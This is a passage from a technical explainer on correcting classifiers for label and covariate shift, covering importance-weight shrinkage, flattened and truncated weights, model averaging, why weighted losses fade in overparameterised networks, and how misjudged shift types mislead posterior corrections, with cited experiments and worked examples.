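and to 0 otherwise. With 1,000 labelled cases and θ_max equal to the true shift, the running example needs about 340 target inputs. With 500 labelled cases, σ and 1/√n nearly cancel and the rule asks for more than half a million. In the reverse shift, from a balanced source to a target with 10% positives, 8 are enough. The rule drops constants and logarithms, so only the orders of magnitude mean anything. It is also cautious: in the example above, full weights already beat no weights with 10 target patients.

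An intermediate λ makes sense for a reason the bound leaves out. The bound adds the two errors as if they always pointed in the same direction. If the estimate of θ is right on average and has an expected squared error V, the expected squared error of the shrunk weights is

(1 − λ)²‖θ‖² + λ²V

which is smallest at λ = ‖θ‖²/(‖θ‖² + V). With 10 target patients in the running example, V is about 9.4 and the best λ is 0.63. With 1,000 patients it is 0.99. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues give another reason. Because θ_max is only an upper limit on the shift, their rule may switch to full weights too early, so a λ between 0 and 1 can be sensible just above the threshold.

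### What the RLLS experiments found

The main test of λ used MNIST with 1,000 source examples and a balanced target. Five of the ten digits each made up only 1% of the source, or about ten examples. The true weights are 10 for these rare digits and 0.53 for the others, which reduces the effective sample size to 19% of the actual size.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues varied the number of target inputs and λ. Training without weights gave the most accurate classifier with very few target inputs, partial weighting was best between 10 and 500, and full weighting was best above 1,000. They report that partial weights raised accuracy by at least 10% over both alternatives when the target sample was small. They repeated the test using three classifiers of different quality to estimate the weights. With the best one, full weighting became the most accurate option at a smaller target sample, as the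 role of σ in the bound would suggest.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 10,000 source and 10,000 target images. When the source classes were uneven and the target classes balanced, RLLS was more accurate than BBSE at every level of shift, and its lead over the unweighted network grew with the shift. Another experiment used a balanced source and an extremely uneven target (Dirichlet, α = 0.01). One or two classes make up most of such a target, so every method was highly accurate, but BBSE and the unweighted network had a much lower macro-F1 than RLLS.

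Other results were less favourable. When Azizzadenesheli and colleagues drew the source proportions from a Dirichlet distribution and kept the target balanced, all the weighted networks had about the same accuracy as the unweighted one. This was true even of a network trained with the true weights, so noise in the estimates can't explain the result. In one MNIST experiment with several rare digits, both RLLS and BBSE were less accurate than the unweighted classifier. They caution that comparing RLLS with BBSE can mislead when the unweighted classifier beats both. They draw no general conclusion about real data, where label shift usually doesn't hold exactly.

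### Shrinking weights that are exactly right

The switching rule deals with uncertainty about the weights. But even developers who know the target proportions exactly may do better with shrunk weights, because of the smaller effective sample size. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, worked out the best amount of shrinkage for a simple linear regression. The population has two groups that share the same slopes but have different intercepts, and only the share of each group changes. For a large sample of size n, the best weights keep a fraction

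λ = 1/(1 + η), with η = s²D / [n d² p(1 − p)]

of the correction. Here s² is the noise variance, D the number of fitted parameters, d the difference between the intercepts, and p the share of one group in the source.

Suppose this group makes up 10% of the source and 50% of the target, the model has 10 parameters, and s² and d are both 1. With 100 examples, the best λ is 0.47, so the developers should train as if the group made up 29% of the target. With 1,000 examples, the best λ is 0.90. When the groups differ less, the developers should shrink the weights more, because there is less bias to remove.

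Most models have no such formula, so Holstege and colleagues search for the weights. They hold out some of the source data, train on the rest with candidate weights, and keep the candidates with the lowest held-out loss. That loss uses the full weights because it has to represent the target. Noise affects it less because it is used to choose only one weight per group, not a whole model.

They tested this on two image datasets and one text dataset, retraining only the last layer of a neural network. They tuned the weights of five existing methods on each dataset. Accuracy, on the measure each method is designed to improve, rose significantly at the 10% level in 12 of the 15 cases. Only five gains exceeded 1%, and the largest was 5.6%. On one of the image datasets, the gain was largest when they kept about 10% of the data. It was smaller with 5%, probably because the held-out set was too small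 to choose weights reliably.

### Flattened, relative and truncated weights

Under covariate shift, the weights q(x)/p(x) can be much more extreme. The oldest remedy is to raise them to a power γ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no weighting and 1 means full weighting. Shimodaira introduced it in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. With γ = 0.5, the coughing town's weights of 1.92 and 0.68 become 1.39 and 0.82.

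In the straight-line example, where the source inputs follow N(0,1) and the target inputs N(1,1), raising the weight exp(x − ½) to the power γ gives a multiple of exp(γx). These weights would correct for a target of N(γ,1), so γ = 0.5 moves the source halfway to the target. The best line for y = x² is then y = 0.75 + x. Its squared error on the target is 3.1, compared with 7 without weights and 2 with full weights. The effective sample size is 78% of the actual sample size, compared with 37% for full weights. As with label shift, half of the correction removes about four fifths of the avoidable error.

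Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011) point out in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* that flattening still requires developers to estimate the full ratio, which is the hard part, and that raising a bad estimate to a power does not fix it. They instead estimate the relative ratio, which compares the target with a mixture that takes a share α from the target and the rest from the source. Liu, Fan and colleagues convert this ratio back to the ordinary one, but Yamada and colleagues use it directly as the weight in the loss. An α of 0 gives the full weights, and an α of 1 leaves the examples unweighted.

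They compared the weights on recognising what a person is doing from the motion sensor in a phone-like device they wear. The labelled data came from 20 existing users, and the target was a new user with only unlabelled recordings. For each pair of activities, they trained a kernel logistic regression on 500 labelled examples and estimated the weights with the help of 200 unlabelled ones. The table shows the average accuracy over 100 runs.

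| Accuracy (%) | No weights | Relative, α = 0.5 | Flattened, γ = 0.5 | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking or running | 80.3 | 88.9 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Walking or cycling | 88.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 85.4 |
| Walking or taking a train | 98.5 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.3 |

Every kind of weighting improved accuracy a lot on the running task. On the cycling task, full and flattened weights did worse than no weights, which Yamada and colleagues attribute to unstable estimates of the full ratio. Relative weights had the highest average accuracy on all three tasks, but they led by about a percentage point on the last two, and accuracy on the cycling task varied by several points between runs.

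Truncation, a cruder method, lowers every weight above a chosen limit to that limit. In the straight-line example, capping the weights at 2.2, their 90th percentile, raises the effective sample size from 37% to 61%. But it also biases the fit where the target has many inputs and the source has few. The developers can reduce this bias by raising the limit as the source sample grows.

### Averaging over the exponents

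*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) fits a linear regression for each of several exponents, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and averages the fits instead of choosing one exponent. The averaging weights are non-negative and add up to one.

Choosing the shares requires estimating each average's error on the target without target labels. Zhang and colleagues use the fully weighted fit as a stand-in for the truth because it is nearly unbiased, though noisy. They measure how far each average's predictions are from that fit's predictions on the target inputs. Minimizing this distance alone would always select the fully weighted fit, which has a distance of zero from itself, so they add a penalty for the noise that an average shares with that fit. A penalty factor of 2 makes the criterion an almost unbiased estimate of the error. They also try the larger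 factor log n, where n is the smaller of the two sample sizes.

If the linear model is misspecified, the error of the average approaches that of the best possible combination as the samples grow. If the model is correct, the average moves towards the unweighted fit, but only if the penalty factor grows with the sample size, as log n does. The theory requires the density ratio to be bounded above and covers only linear regression with squared error.

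Zhang and colleagues tested the method on US birth records, using 2016 as the source and 2024 as the target. They predicted birth weight from characteristics of the mother, pregnancy and infant, with 1,000 unlabelled target records and 1,000 repetitions. The table gives the average squared error above that of the best method in each repetition, in thousandths of a squared kilogram.

| Labelled births | Average over exponents (log n) | One exponent, chosen by cross-validation | No weights | Full weights | Truncated at the 90th percentile |
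|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 150 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Averaging did best at every sample size. Using the full weights did worse than using no weights, and truncating them hardly helped. But the differences are tiny. A prediction that misses by 400 grams has a squared error of 160 on this scale, so with 200 births a hospital would not notice which method its developers had used.

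### Penalising the model

Developers can also leave the weights alone and penalise the model. Gogolashvili (2022), in *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift*, studied this for kernel ridge regression under label shift. The method minimises

(1/n) × sum over source examples of w(y)(f(x) − y)² + τ × (roughness of f)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. If no weight exceeds W, the error on the target shrinks as the sample grows at the same rate as it would without any shift, except that n/W takes the place of n. With a largest weight of 5, as in the running example, developers may need five times as many labelled examples to guarantee the same error. No method can improve on this dependence on W in the worst case. The penalty should also be larger when W is larger, since weighting makes the fit noisier. Ma and colleagues found the opposite for unweighted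 regression under covariate shift, where a larger shift calls for a smaller penalty.

The theory assumes that the developers know the weights. Gogolashvili also shows that under covariate shift, wrong weights do little harm to a flexible enough model. Under label shift, the weights determine which function the model is learning, and neither more data nor a more flexible model removes the error from wrong weights. In a small simulation with 200 training points, unweighted regression with a correct model did as well as weighted regression under covariate shift but much worse under label shift.

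With two classes, only the ratio of the errors in the two weights matters. If the weights are η(pos) and η(neg) times their true values, the classifier ends up flagging cases whose true target probability exceeds

η(neg) / [η(pos) + η(neg)]

instead of 0.5. The half-shrunk weights in the running example are 0.6 and 1.4 times the true ones, so the classifier flags a patient only when the probability of being positive is above 0.7. Without weights the threshold is 0.9. Shrinkage therefore has the same effect as treating a false alarm as worse than a miss, and a developer who wants to keep this bias from persisting has to let λ approach 1 as the data grow. A penalty on the model reduces noise without building in such a threshold, although a strong one has biases of its own. In neural networks, an L2 penalty on the network's parameters plays the corresponding role.

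### Choosing the shrinkage without target labels

In most experiments, the researchers had the target labels and could see which λ was best. Developers without those labels need another way to choose it. Yamada and colleagues list three methods for choosing the exponent: Shimodaira's version of the Akaike information criterion, a related criterion for linear models, and importance-weighted cross-validation, which works for any model. All three estimate the loss on the target from source labels and the full weights.

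*A One-step Approach to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) notes that the weights used in cross-validation are themselves estimates. Suppose the developers in the running example have five target patients, two of whom the classifier flags, so they estimate that 86% of the target is positive. Cross-validation then tests each candidate on a reweighted source in which 86% of cases are positive. With plenty of labelled data, the fully weighted classifier scores best on that source, but its accuracy on the real target is 0.75, compared with 0.84 for the half-shrunk one. Cross-validation can show that a few heavily weighted examples are making the fit unstable, but not that the estimated target proportions are wrong, because it judges every candidate by those same proportions.

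For that second kind of error, developers can estimate V by repeatedly resampling the source and target data, recomputing the weights, and measuring how much they vary. The formula λ = ‖θ‖²/(‖θ‖² + V) also needs the true size of the shift. Using the estimated size makes λ too large on average, because noise inflates the estimate. The RLLS rule avoids this by using θ_max, which developers have to guess. The rule depends on the sample sizes, and Azizzadenesheli and colleagues say that a choice based on the data would be preferable. The averaging method requires choosing a penalty factor, 2 or log n, instead of an exponent.

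Shrinking towards 1 also assumes that, without good evidence, the target is most likely to resemble the source. If a hospital's training data come from August and it is now January, last January's class proportions would be a better starting point, and the developers could shrink the weights towards the values those proportions imply.

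## Why weighting the loss can lose its effect in deep networks

Developers choose how much shrinkage reduces the effect of the weights. Training a large neural network can also unintentionally reduce or eliminate that effect. This may be why even the true weights did not improve accuracy in one of the RLLS experiments.

### No mistakes left to weigh

Weights change how much each mistake counts. The coughing town's classifier could use only one yes-or-no question, and every question led to some mistakes, so the weights changed which question had the smallest weighted total. A network with more parameters than training examples can often classify every example correctly. Its weighted total is then zero whatever the weights are, so the weights don't favor one such network over another.

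Training usually continues past this point. The standard loss, cross-entropy (also called negative log-likelihood), stays above zero even when every prediction is right, so the network can keep lowering it by making its scores more extreme. Soudry and colleagues studied linear classifiers on separable data, where some straight boundary puts every training example on the correct side. They proved that gradient descent on cross-entropy then approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training examples.

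That boundary depends only on where the examples lie. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a short argument for the case where the weights are whole numbers. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as listing it three times, and listing a point three times does not move it, so the maximum-margin boundary does not change.

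### Four patients

Suppose developers have one blood test result for each of four labelled patients. Three patients are negative, with results of −3, −2 and −1, and one is positive, with a result of 1, so the source has 25% positives. If the target has 75% positives, the weights are 3 for positives and 1/3 for negatives. If the classes follow the normal distributions of the two-Gaussian example, the best cut-off for this target is −0.55.

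The developers fit a logistic regression with log odds ax + b, so its cut-off is −b/a. Any cut-off between −1 and 1 classifies all four patients correctly. Once a is large, the loss on a correctly classified patient is close to exp(−m), where m is the log odds in favour of the true class. The patients at −1 and 1 then account for almost all of the weighted loss, which is about

3 exp(−a − b) + ⅓ exp(−a + b)

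For a given a, this is smallest when exp(2b) = 9, so b = 1.10 and the cut-off is −1.10/a. The weights add a fixed amount to b, while gradient descent keeps increasing a.

| Slope a | Cut-off without weights | Cut-off with weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.58 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| 10 | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| 20 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

Both columns approach 0, the midpoint between the two closest patients, but slowly, because the slope a grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps. At a fixed learning rate, raising the slope from 5 to 10 multiplies the training time by about 150, and raising it from 10 to 20 multiplies it by about 22,000.

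If there were a fifth patient who was negative with a result of 1.5, no cut-off would classify all five correctly. The slope would then stop at a finite value, and the weights would keep their effect. The same is true of logistic regression on the full two-Gaussian population, because its classes overlap.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for squared loss and linear models with more parameters than examples. Each step of gradient descent adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and only one such combination fits every label exactly. Weighting changes the parameters along the way, but training still converges to that solution. In a demonstration on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, weighted and unweighted models with 784 parameters ended with the same parameter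 values. The proof extends to very wide networks, and to methods that change the weights during training, for instance to emphasise the group with the highest loss.

### The Byrd and Lipton experiments

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether realistic networks behave like this. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images of each class, for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They used 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and nine random initialisations. They measured the share of images each network labelled as dogs among the cat and dog test images, the test images of the other eight classes, and random noise.

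Early in training, the share depended strongly on the weights, but the differences shrank, and after 1,000 epochs the share had no clear relation to the weights on any of the three kinds of image. The networks all had test accuracies between 80% and 85%. For a typical test image, 82% of the 17 weightings gave the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random initialisation. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine networks before comparing weightings, which removes some of the randomness. Still, changing the weights by a factor of up to 65,536 seems to have affected the labels no more than changing the random initialisation.

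The weights may have had nothing to correct when the labels were clean, because an image's correct label is the same under any weighting, and Shimodaira showed that a model that can represent the truth does not need weights. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. If 5% of the images that look like cats are labelled "dog", the best classifier for the weighted population labels every image "dog" once the weight ratio in favour of dogs exceeds 19:1. The weights still had little effect on the share of images that the network classified as dogs, because it could memorise the flipped labels too.

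Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, a pretrained language model, on deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, and at that stage the weights clearly affected its predictions. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs that BERT labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle, and by then the effect had faded. This fading helps reconcile Byrd and Lipton's results with the gains that Lipton and colleagues reported from retraining with BBSE's weights. Lipton and colleagues trained for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, while some of Byrd and Lipton's networks needed up to 200 epochs for their test accuracy to converge.

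Removing examples had a different effect from down-weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton trained on fewer dogs than cats, the networks labelled more images as cats, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. The example of the four patients shows why removal can matter. Down-weighting the negative patient at −1 leaves the final cut-off at 0, but removing that patient moves it to −0.5, halfway between −2 and 1. However, removal leaves a smaller training set, and the new cut-off depends on which examples happen to remain.

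### Penalties and batch normalisation

An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, so it discourages the very large parameters that make the loss weights irrelevant. In the cats and dogs experiment, it restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton expected this difference because dropout does not penalise large parameters.

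Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, also preserved some of the weights' effect. After 1,000 epochs, a residual network still responded to the weights with batch normalisation but not without it. Byrd and Lipton could not identify the mechanism. Batch normalisation limits the influence of large parameters in every layer except the last, but the last layer's parameters still grew large in their experiments.

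They object to relying on the penalty because its strength then determines how much the weights count. Suppose the developers add τa²/2 to the loss of the four-patient classifier and keep the weights fixed. With τ = 0.13, the slope stops at 2 and the cut-off is −0.58, close to the best value. With τ = 0.0027 the cut-off is −0.22, and with τ = 0.000009 it is −0.11. The theory of importance weighting doesn't specify which τ to use.

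A weak penalty may have no effect. Zhai and colleagues proved that if a very wide network with a penalty still reaches a training error below ε on the squared loss, its outputs differ from those of an unweighted, unpenalised network by at most a multiple of √ε. The penalty must therefore be strong enough to noticeably worsen the network's fit to its training data. In their six-image test, the weighted and unweighted models were identical with a penalty of 0.1 but differed with a penalty of 10.

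### Speed of training and early stopping

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, agree that the weights do not change where training ends on separable data, but prove that they change how fast it gets there. For a linear classifier, the distance from the maximum-margin direction after t steps is at most a constant times

(log n + KL(p*, w) + M) / (γ log t)

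Here n is the number of examples, M limits the size of the weights, and γ is the largest achievable margin. KL(p*, w) measures how far the weights are from p*, a set of weights concentrated on the examples nearest the boundary. Training is faster if the weights favour those examples, but that is a different aim from matching the target population. The paper also proves that the weights do have a lasting effect when no straight boundary separates the data.

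Their bound on a network's error in a shifted population has two main parts. One is the share of training examples, weighted by their true importance weights, that the network classifies wrongly or by less than a chosen margin. The other grows as the effective sample size shrinks. Weights that match the target population can lower the bound by pushing the decision boundary away from examples that are common in that population. But the bound is only an upper limit, so lowering it may not lower the error. Their experiments used small artificial datasets and a network with five hidden units. They also warn that a strong penalty or early stopping makes the weights matter but doesn't guarantee better predictions.

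Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why weighting helps early in training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With an unweighted loss, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, to separate common from rare digits by step 150, and to tell the rare digits apart only at step 183. With loss weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70.

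They then analysed a simplified network in which each example's internal representation is free to take any value. Suppose common classes are R times as frequent as rare ones. Without weights, the delay between learning the first and the last distinction is √R − 1 times the time taken to learn the first. With weights inversely proportional to the square root of the class frequency, this ratio is at most 0.41 for any R. For R = 10, the ratios are 2.2 without weights and 0.13 with them. Training reaches the same final state with or without the weights. The analysis uses squared loss and covers only the training examples, so it does not show how much early stopping improves test accuracy.

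Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, recommend almost the opposite schedule. They first train without weights, so that the network learns a good representation of the inputs, and add the weights only later. The two findings are compatible if the weights mostly affect the decision boundary and training ends before their effect fades. Zhai and colleagues are more sceptical. They cite large comparisons on real applications in which reweighting brought no significant improvement, even with early stopping.

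### Losses that keep the weights' effect

Wang and colleagues blame the shape of the loss. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as the margin m grows, so a fixed weight is equivalent to a small shift in m, which becomes negligible as the margins grow. They replace the loss for large margins with one that falls only as a power of m:

loss = 1 / [m − (β − 1)]^α for m ≥ β

They prove that a linear classifier on separable data then approaches the direction that minimises the sum of w/m^α over the examples, with the parameters scaled to length one. This direction depends on the weights, so they still affect the classifier however long training lasts. For the four patients and α = 1, the cut-off converges to −0.31 with weights and to 0.05 without them.

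This is closer than 0 to the best cut-off, but not equal to it. Ordinary weights no longer have their usual justification in this setting. For an artificial problem with many features and a balanced target, Wang and colleagues proved that using roughly the cube of the ordinary weight ratio makes the error small, while the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe enough.

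The experiment tested the loss on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 images of cats and 500 of dogs, with a fifth of these held out for validation. The test set had 1,000 images of each. Every network was trained until it fitted all the training images, except those in the last row of the table.

| Accuracy on balanced test images (%) | Cross-entropy | Polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 60.5 | 56.4 |
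| Ordinary weights | 57.8 | 60.4 |
| Ordinary weights raised to the power 3/2 | 57.4 | 63.0 |
| Ordinary weights, stopped early | 62.5 | 63.4 |

With cross-entropy, the weights did not help unless training stopped early. With early stopping, the choice of loss changed the result by only about one point. Wang and colleagues decided when to stop by measuring accuracy on weighted validation images, which requires no target labels if the weights are known.

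Another group of methods puts the class proportions inside the loss. The logit-adjusted loss adds log p(y) to each class's raw score during training but not at prediction time, which trains the network for a target with equal class proportions. For any other target, the added term is −log w(y). Cao and colleagues' loss instead uses larger margins for rarer classes.

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021) proved in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* that added terms of this kind also lose their effect on separable data, where a linear classifier ends at the same maximum-margin boundary as with plain cross-entropy. Multiplying the raw scores by a different factor for each class does change the final boundary, because it changes the ratio of the margins. If the positive patient's margin must be three times the negative patients' margin, the cut-off in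 the four-patient example ends at −0.5. Kini and colleagues also found that such factors can harm the rare class early in training and that added terms counteract this, so their loss combines the two.

Developers have to tune the ratio of margins, which is not the same as the importance weight. When Wang and colleagues tuned the combined loss within the range that Kini and colleagues had published, it reached 58.6% on the cats and dogs task. A wider search raised this to 69.3%, compared with 67.3% for a tuned polynomial loss and 66.9% for a tuned logit-adjusted loss. The best logit-adjusted loss multiplied its log p(y) terms by 3, although the theoretical multiplier is 1. The example of the four patients suggests why a larger multiplier can help. When the slope has grown to 10, keeping the cut-off at −0.55 requires b = 5.5, which is 2.5 times the theoretical term, log 9.

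### What the 2025 and 2026 studies add

Vo and Truong (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cats and dogs experiment with three random initialisations and weights up to 128:1. The effect of the weights had disappeared by about epoch 230. An L2 penalty restored some of it when the training classes were balanced. When the classes were imbalanced and the weights were meant to correct this, neither the weights nor the penalty helped. They also tested covariate shift, but all their networks scored about 50% on a two-class task, so that test cannot show whether weighting works.

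*Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) extends the theory to a class of two-layer networks that choose a treatment for each patient, with training examples weighted by how well earlier patients did. It proves that positive weights change the path of training but not the maximum-margin problem that the network ends up solving. If that problem has several solutions, the weights may still influence which one the network reaches.

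Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, tested different multiples of the log p(y) term on several image datasets with very unequal class sizes. On most of them, a multiple other than the theoretical value of 1 gave the highest average recall. They argue that the theory assumes unlimited data, while a real network also generalises worse on rare classes. In a network trained on an imbalanced version of ImageNet, recall for the rarest classes was almost half as high on test images as on training images. Reweighting examples that the network already classifies correctly would not directly close that gap.

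For large pretrained models, the number of fine-tuning epochs matters a great deal. The BERT experiment suggests that weights do affect a model after the usual few epochs, by an amount that depends on when training stops. Zhai and colleagues add that the final solution depends on the training examples and the starting point, so better pretraining can improve robustness to a shift where weights cannot. Developers can also fine-tune too much, as *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model: Heavy Fine-Tuning Hurts* argues. That paper fine-tunes pretrained models with a logit-adjusted loss.

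### When to correct the probabilities instead

Under label shift, retraining with weights is a poor choice for a network that fits nearly all its training examples. The posterior correction is usually better if the developers have held-out source examples for calibration. Without calibration, the correction can lose its effect in the same way as the weights. Suppose unweighted training on the four patients has produced log odds of 10x. The correction adds log 9 = 2.20, which moves the cut-off only to −0.22. With enough held-out patients, bias-corrected temperature scaling would first restore the true source log odds, 2x − 1.10. The correction then gives 2x + 1.10, with a cut-off of −0.55, the best for this target.

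Retraining with a weighted loss remains useful for models too simple to fit the data, and under covariate shift. Developers who retrain a deep network under covariate shift should treat the stopping time and the regularization penalty as part of the correction, and choose both using weighted validation data.

Many developers have already trained with weights and don't know how much of the effect survived. Correcting the probabilities after weighted training would normally count the shift twice. But *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (2024) reports that correcting the scores of networks trained on a reweighted loss added about 4% to their average recall on four image collections, which suggests that the weights had only part of their intended effect. The same survey considers a correction redundant after training with a logit-adjusted loss. *Prior2Posterior* found smaller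 gains of 0.2 to 1.7 points from correcting networks trained with ten existing methods for imbalanced data.

Developers can check whether the weights took effect by weighting held-out source examples by w(y) and averaging the network's scores on them. In the running example, the average score for "positive" should be 50% if the weights took full effect and about 26% if they had none. Fitting a temperature and class biases to the same weighted examples then adds whatever part of the correction is missing, without applying any of it twice.

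## When the assumed kind of shift is not the real one

Developers can use held-out source examples to calibrate a classifier, choose how far to shrink its weights and check that the weights took effect. But these examples cannot show whether the members of a class look different in the target population. If label shift does not hold, BBSE and EM still return class proportions, and the posterior correction still uses them.

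### How changed inputs pass for a changed prevalence

Take a classifier with recall R and false-positive rate F on the source. In the target, a share π of cases is positive, but the inputs have changed within each class, so the classifier's real rates there are R′ and F′. It flags a share πR′ + (1 − π)F′ of the target. BBSE subtracts F from this share and divides by R − F, which is correct only if the old rates still hold. The result is

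estimated share of positives = π + [π(R′ − R) + (1 − π)(F′ − F)] / (R − F)

The term in square brackets is the change in the flagged share caused by the changed inputs. The formula counts all of it as prevalence, and dividing by R − F magnifies it by a factor of 2.3 in the running example. When positives are rare, even a small rise in the false-positive rate has a large effect, because that rate applies to nearly everyone.

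Suppose the clinic in the two-Gaussian example buys a new analyser whose results are all 0.5 too high. The share of positive patients is still 10%.

| Classifier | Assumed share of positives | Cut-off on x | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 10% | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Corrected with BBSE | 22% | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Corrected with EM | 29% | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
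| Cut-off raised by 0.5 | 10% | 1.60 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

The analyser raises the flagged share from 6.2% to 11.5%, so BBSE wrongly estimates that the prevalence has more than doubled. EM does worse because it uses every patient's score, and the analyser adds 1 to the log odds of every patient, flagged or not. The correct adjustment is to subtract 1 from the log odds, but BBSE adds 0.93 and EM adds 1.32, so both make the classifier less accurate than it was uncorrected.

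Nothing in the output looks wrong, because 22% is a plausible prevalence. More target patients would only narrow the margin of error around that estimate. If the analyser read 0.5 too low instead, BBSE would estimate a prevalence of 3%, and the correction would cut recall from 0.27 to 0.11.

### Corrections that had the true proportions

A correction can also give poor results when label shift does hold. The developers may have estimated the class proportions badly, or they may be using a metric that the correction does not maximise. Using the true proportions rules out the first cause, and comparing accuracy or the quality of the probabilities with macro-F1 helps to identify the second.

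In *MASH-Bench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) ran the correction with the true proportions. They merged four US databases of mass shootings, with 6,968 incidents in all, and trained classifiers to sort incidents into four severity classes based on the number of victims. The inputs included the type of place and the perpetrator's age, gender and recorded mental health. They trained on three databases and tested on the fourth, with five random seeds.

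The Gun Violence Archive supplies 6,162 of the incidents and, unlike the other three databases, lists five of the input features as "Unknown" for every incident. The top class is also much rarer in it, with 2 incidents if the researchers use fixed victim thresholds and 11 if they derive the thresholds from the training data. In the other databases, between 2% and 36% of incidents are in the top class.

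| Test database | Recall, uncorrected | Recall, corrected | Precision, uncorrected | Precision, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Mother Jones | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Stanford | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Gun Violence Archive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the Kaggle row, the correction behaves as it should when a class is rarer in the target than in the training data. Sharma and Sharma had repeated rare examples until all four classes were equally common, so the correction lowers the probability of the top class, which reduces recall and raises precision. On the Stanford data, both recall and precision fell. That database has few top-class incidents (6 or 37, depending on the thresholds), so a recall of 0.04 amounts to one or two incidents and the row is mostly noise. The absolute levels are also uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper the same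 uncorrected classifier has recalls of 0.79 to 0.95 on these three databases, under settings the paper describes as the same.

The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than Sharma and Sharma take them to be. They regard the zeros as their cleanest evidence that missing features, and not prevalence, are the main problem. But correcting the top class's prevalence from an equal share to 0.03% lowers its probability more than any other class's, so the correction could not have added any flags or improved recall on that class. Even with excellent features, the most accurate rule would flag almost nobody at that prevalence.

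Their other experiment is more convincing. They hid the same five features in all four databases and retrained. Recall on the top class fell from 0.54 to 0 on Kaggle, from 0.64 to 0 on Mother Jones and from 0.80 to 0 on Stanford, so a classifier without those features can't find the worst incidents in any of the databases. The classifier also ranked cases poorly on the Gun Violence Archive, whatever the threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall, was 0.007 there and between 0.16 and 0.43 on the other databases. The label shift assumption fails here because a record full of unknowns does not resemble a complete record of the same class, and reweighting the classes can't restore the missing details.

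Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, compared known and estimated proportions in the same experiment. They used three English datasets of texts that people had labelled with emotions: GoEmotions (Reddit comments), XED (film subtitles) and BRIGHTER (social media posts). They trained a language model on each dataset and applied it to the other two, for five emotions, which gives 30 transfers. They calculated the excess error due to transfer as the model's Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, 1 or 0) minus the score of a model trained on the target dataset.

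| Correction | What it needs from the target | Mean excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.112 |
| EM | Unlabelled texts | 0.122 |
| EM after calibration on the source | Unlabelled texts | 0.125 |
| Posterior correction with labelled prevalences | The share of each label | 0.055 |
| Fitted intercept | Labelled texts | 0.031 |
| Any order-preserving adjustment | Labelled texts | 0.023 |

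The correction with labelled prevalences halved the excess error and helped in 28 of the 30 transfers. EM applies the same formula, so the gap between 0.055 and 0.122 comes from its estimates of the proportions. Calibrating the scores on source data first did not help, so the overconfidence that makes EM inaccurate under true label shift was probably not the main cause of the poor estimates. The more likely cause, suggested by the analyser example, is that fearful film subtitles don't read like fearful Reddit comments, and EM treats the resulting difference in scores as a difference in prevalence.

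The error of 0.055 that remains after correction with known prevalences is mostly due to the label shift assumption. Under pure label shift, the constant implied by the prevalences would be the best one to add to the log odds, but a constant fitted to labelled target texts removed almost half of the remaining error. The choice of metric doesn't explain the error, because the Brier score rewards accurate probabilities, which the posterior correction is meant to produce.

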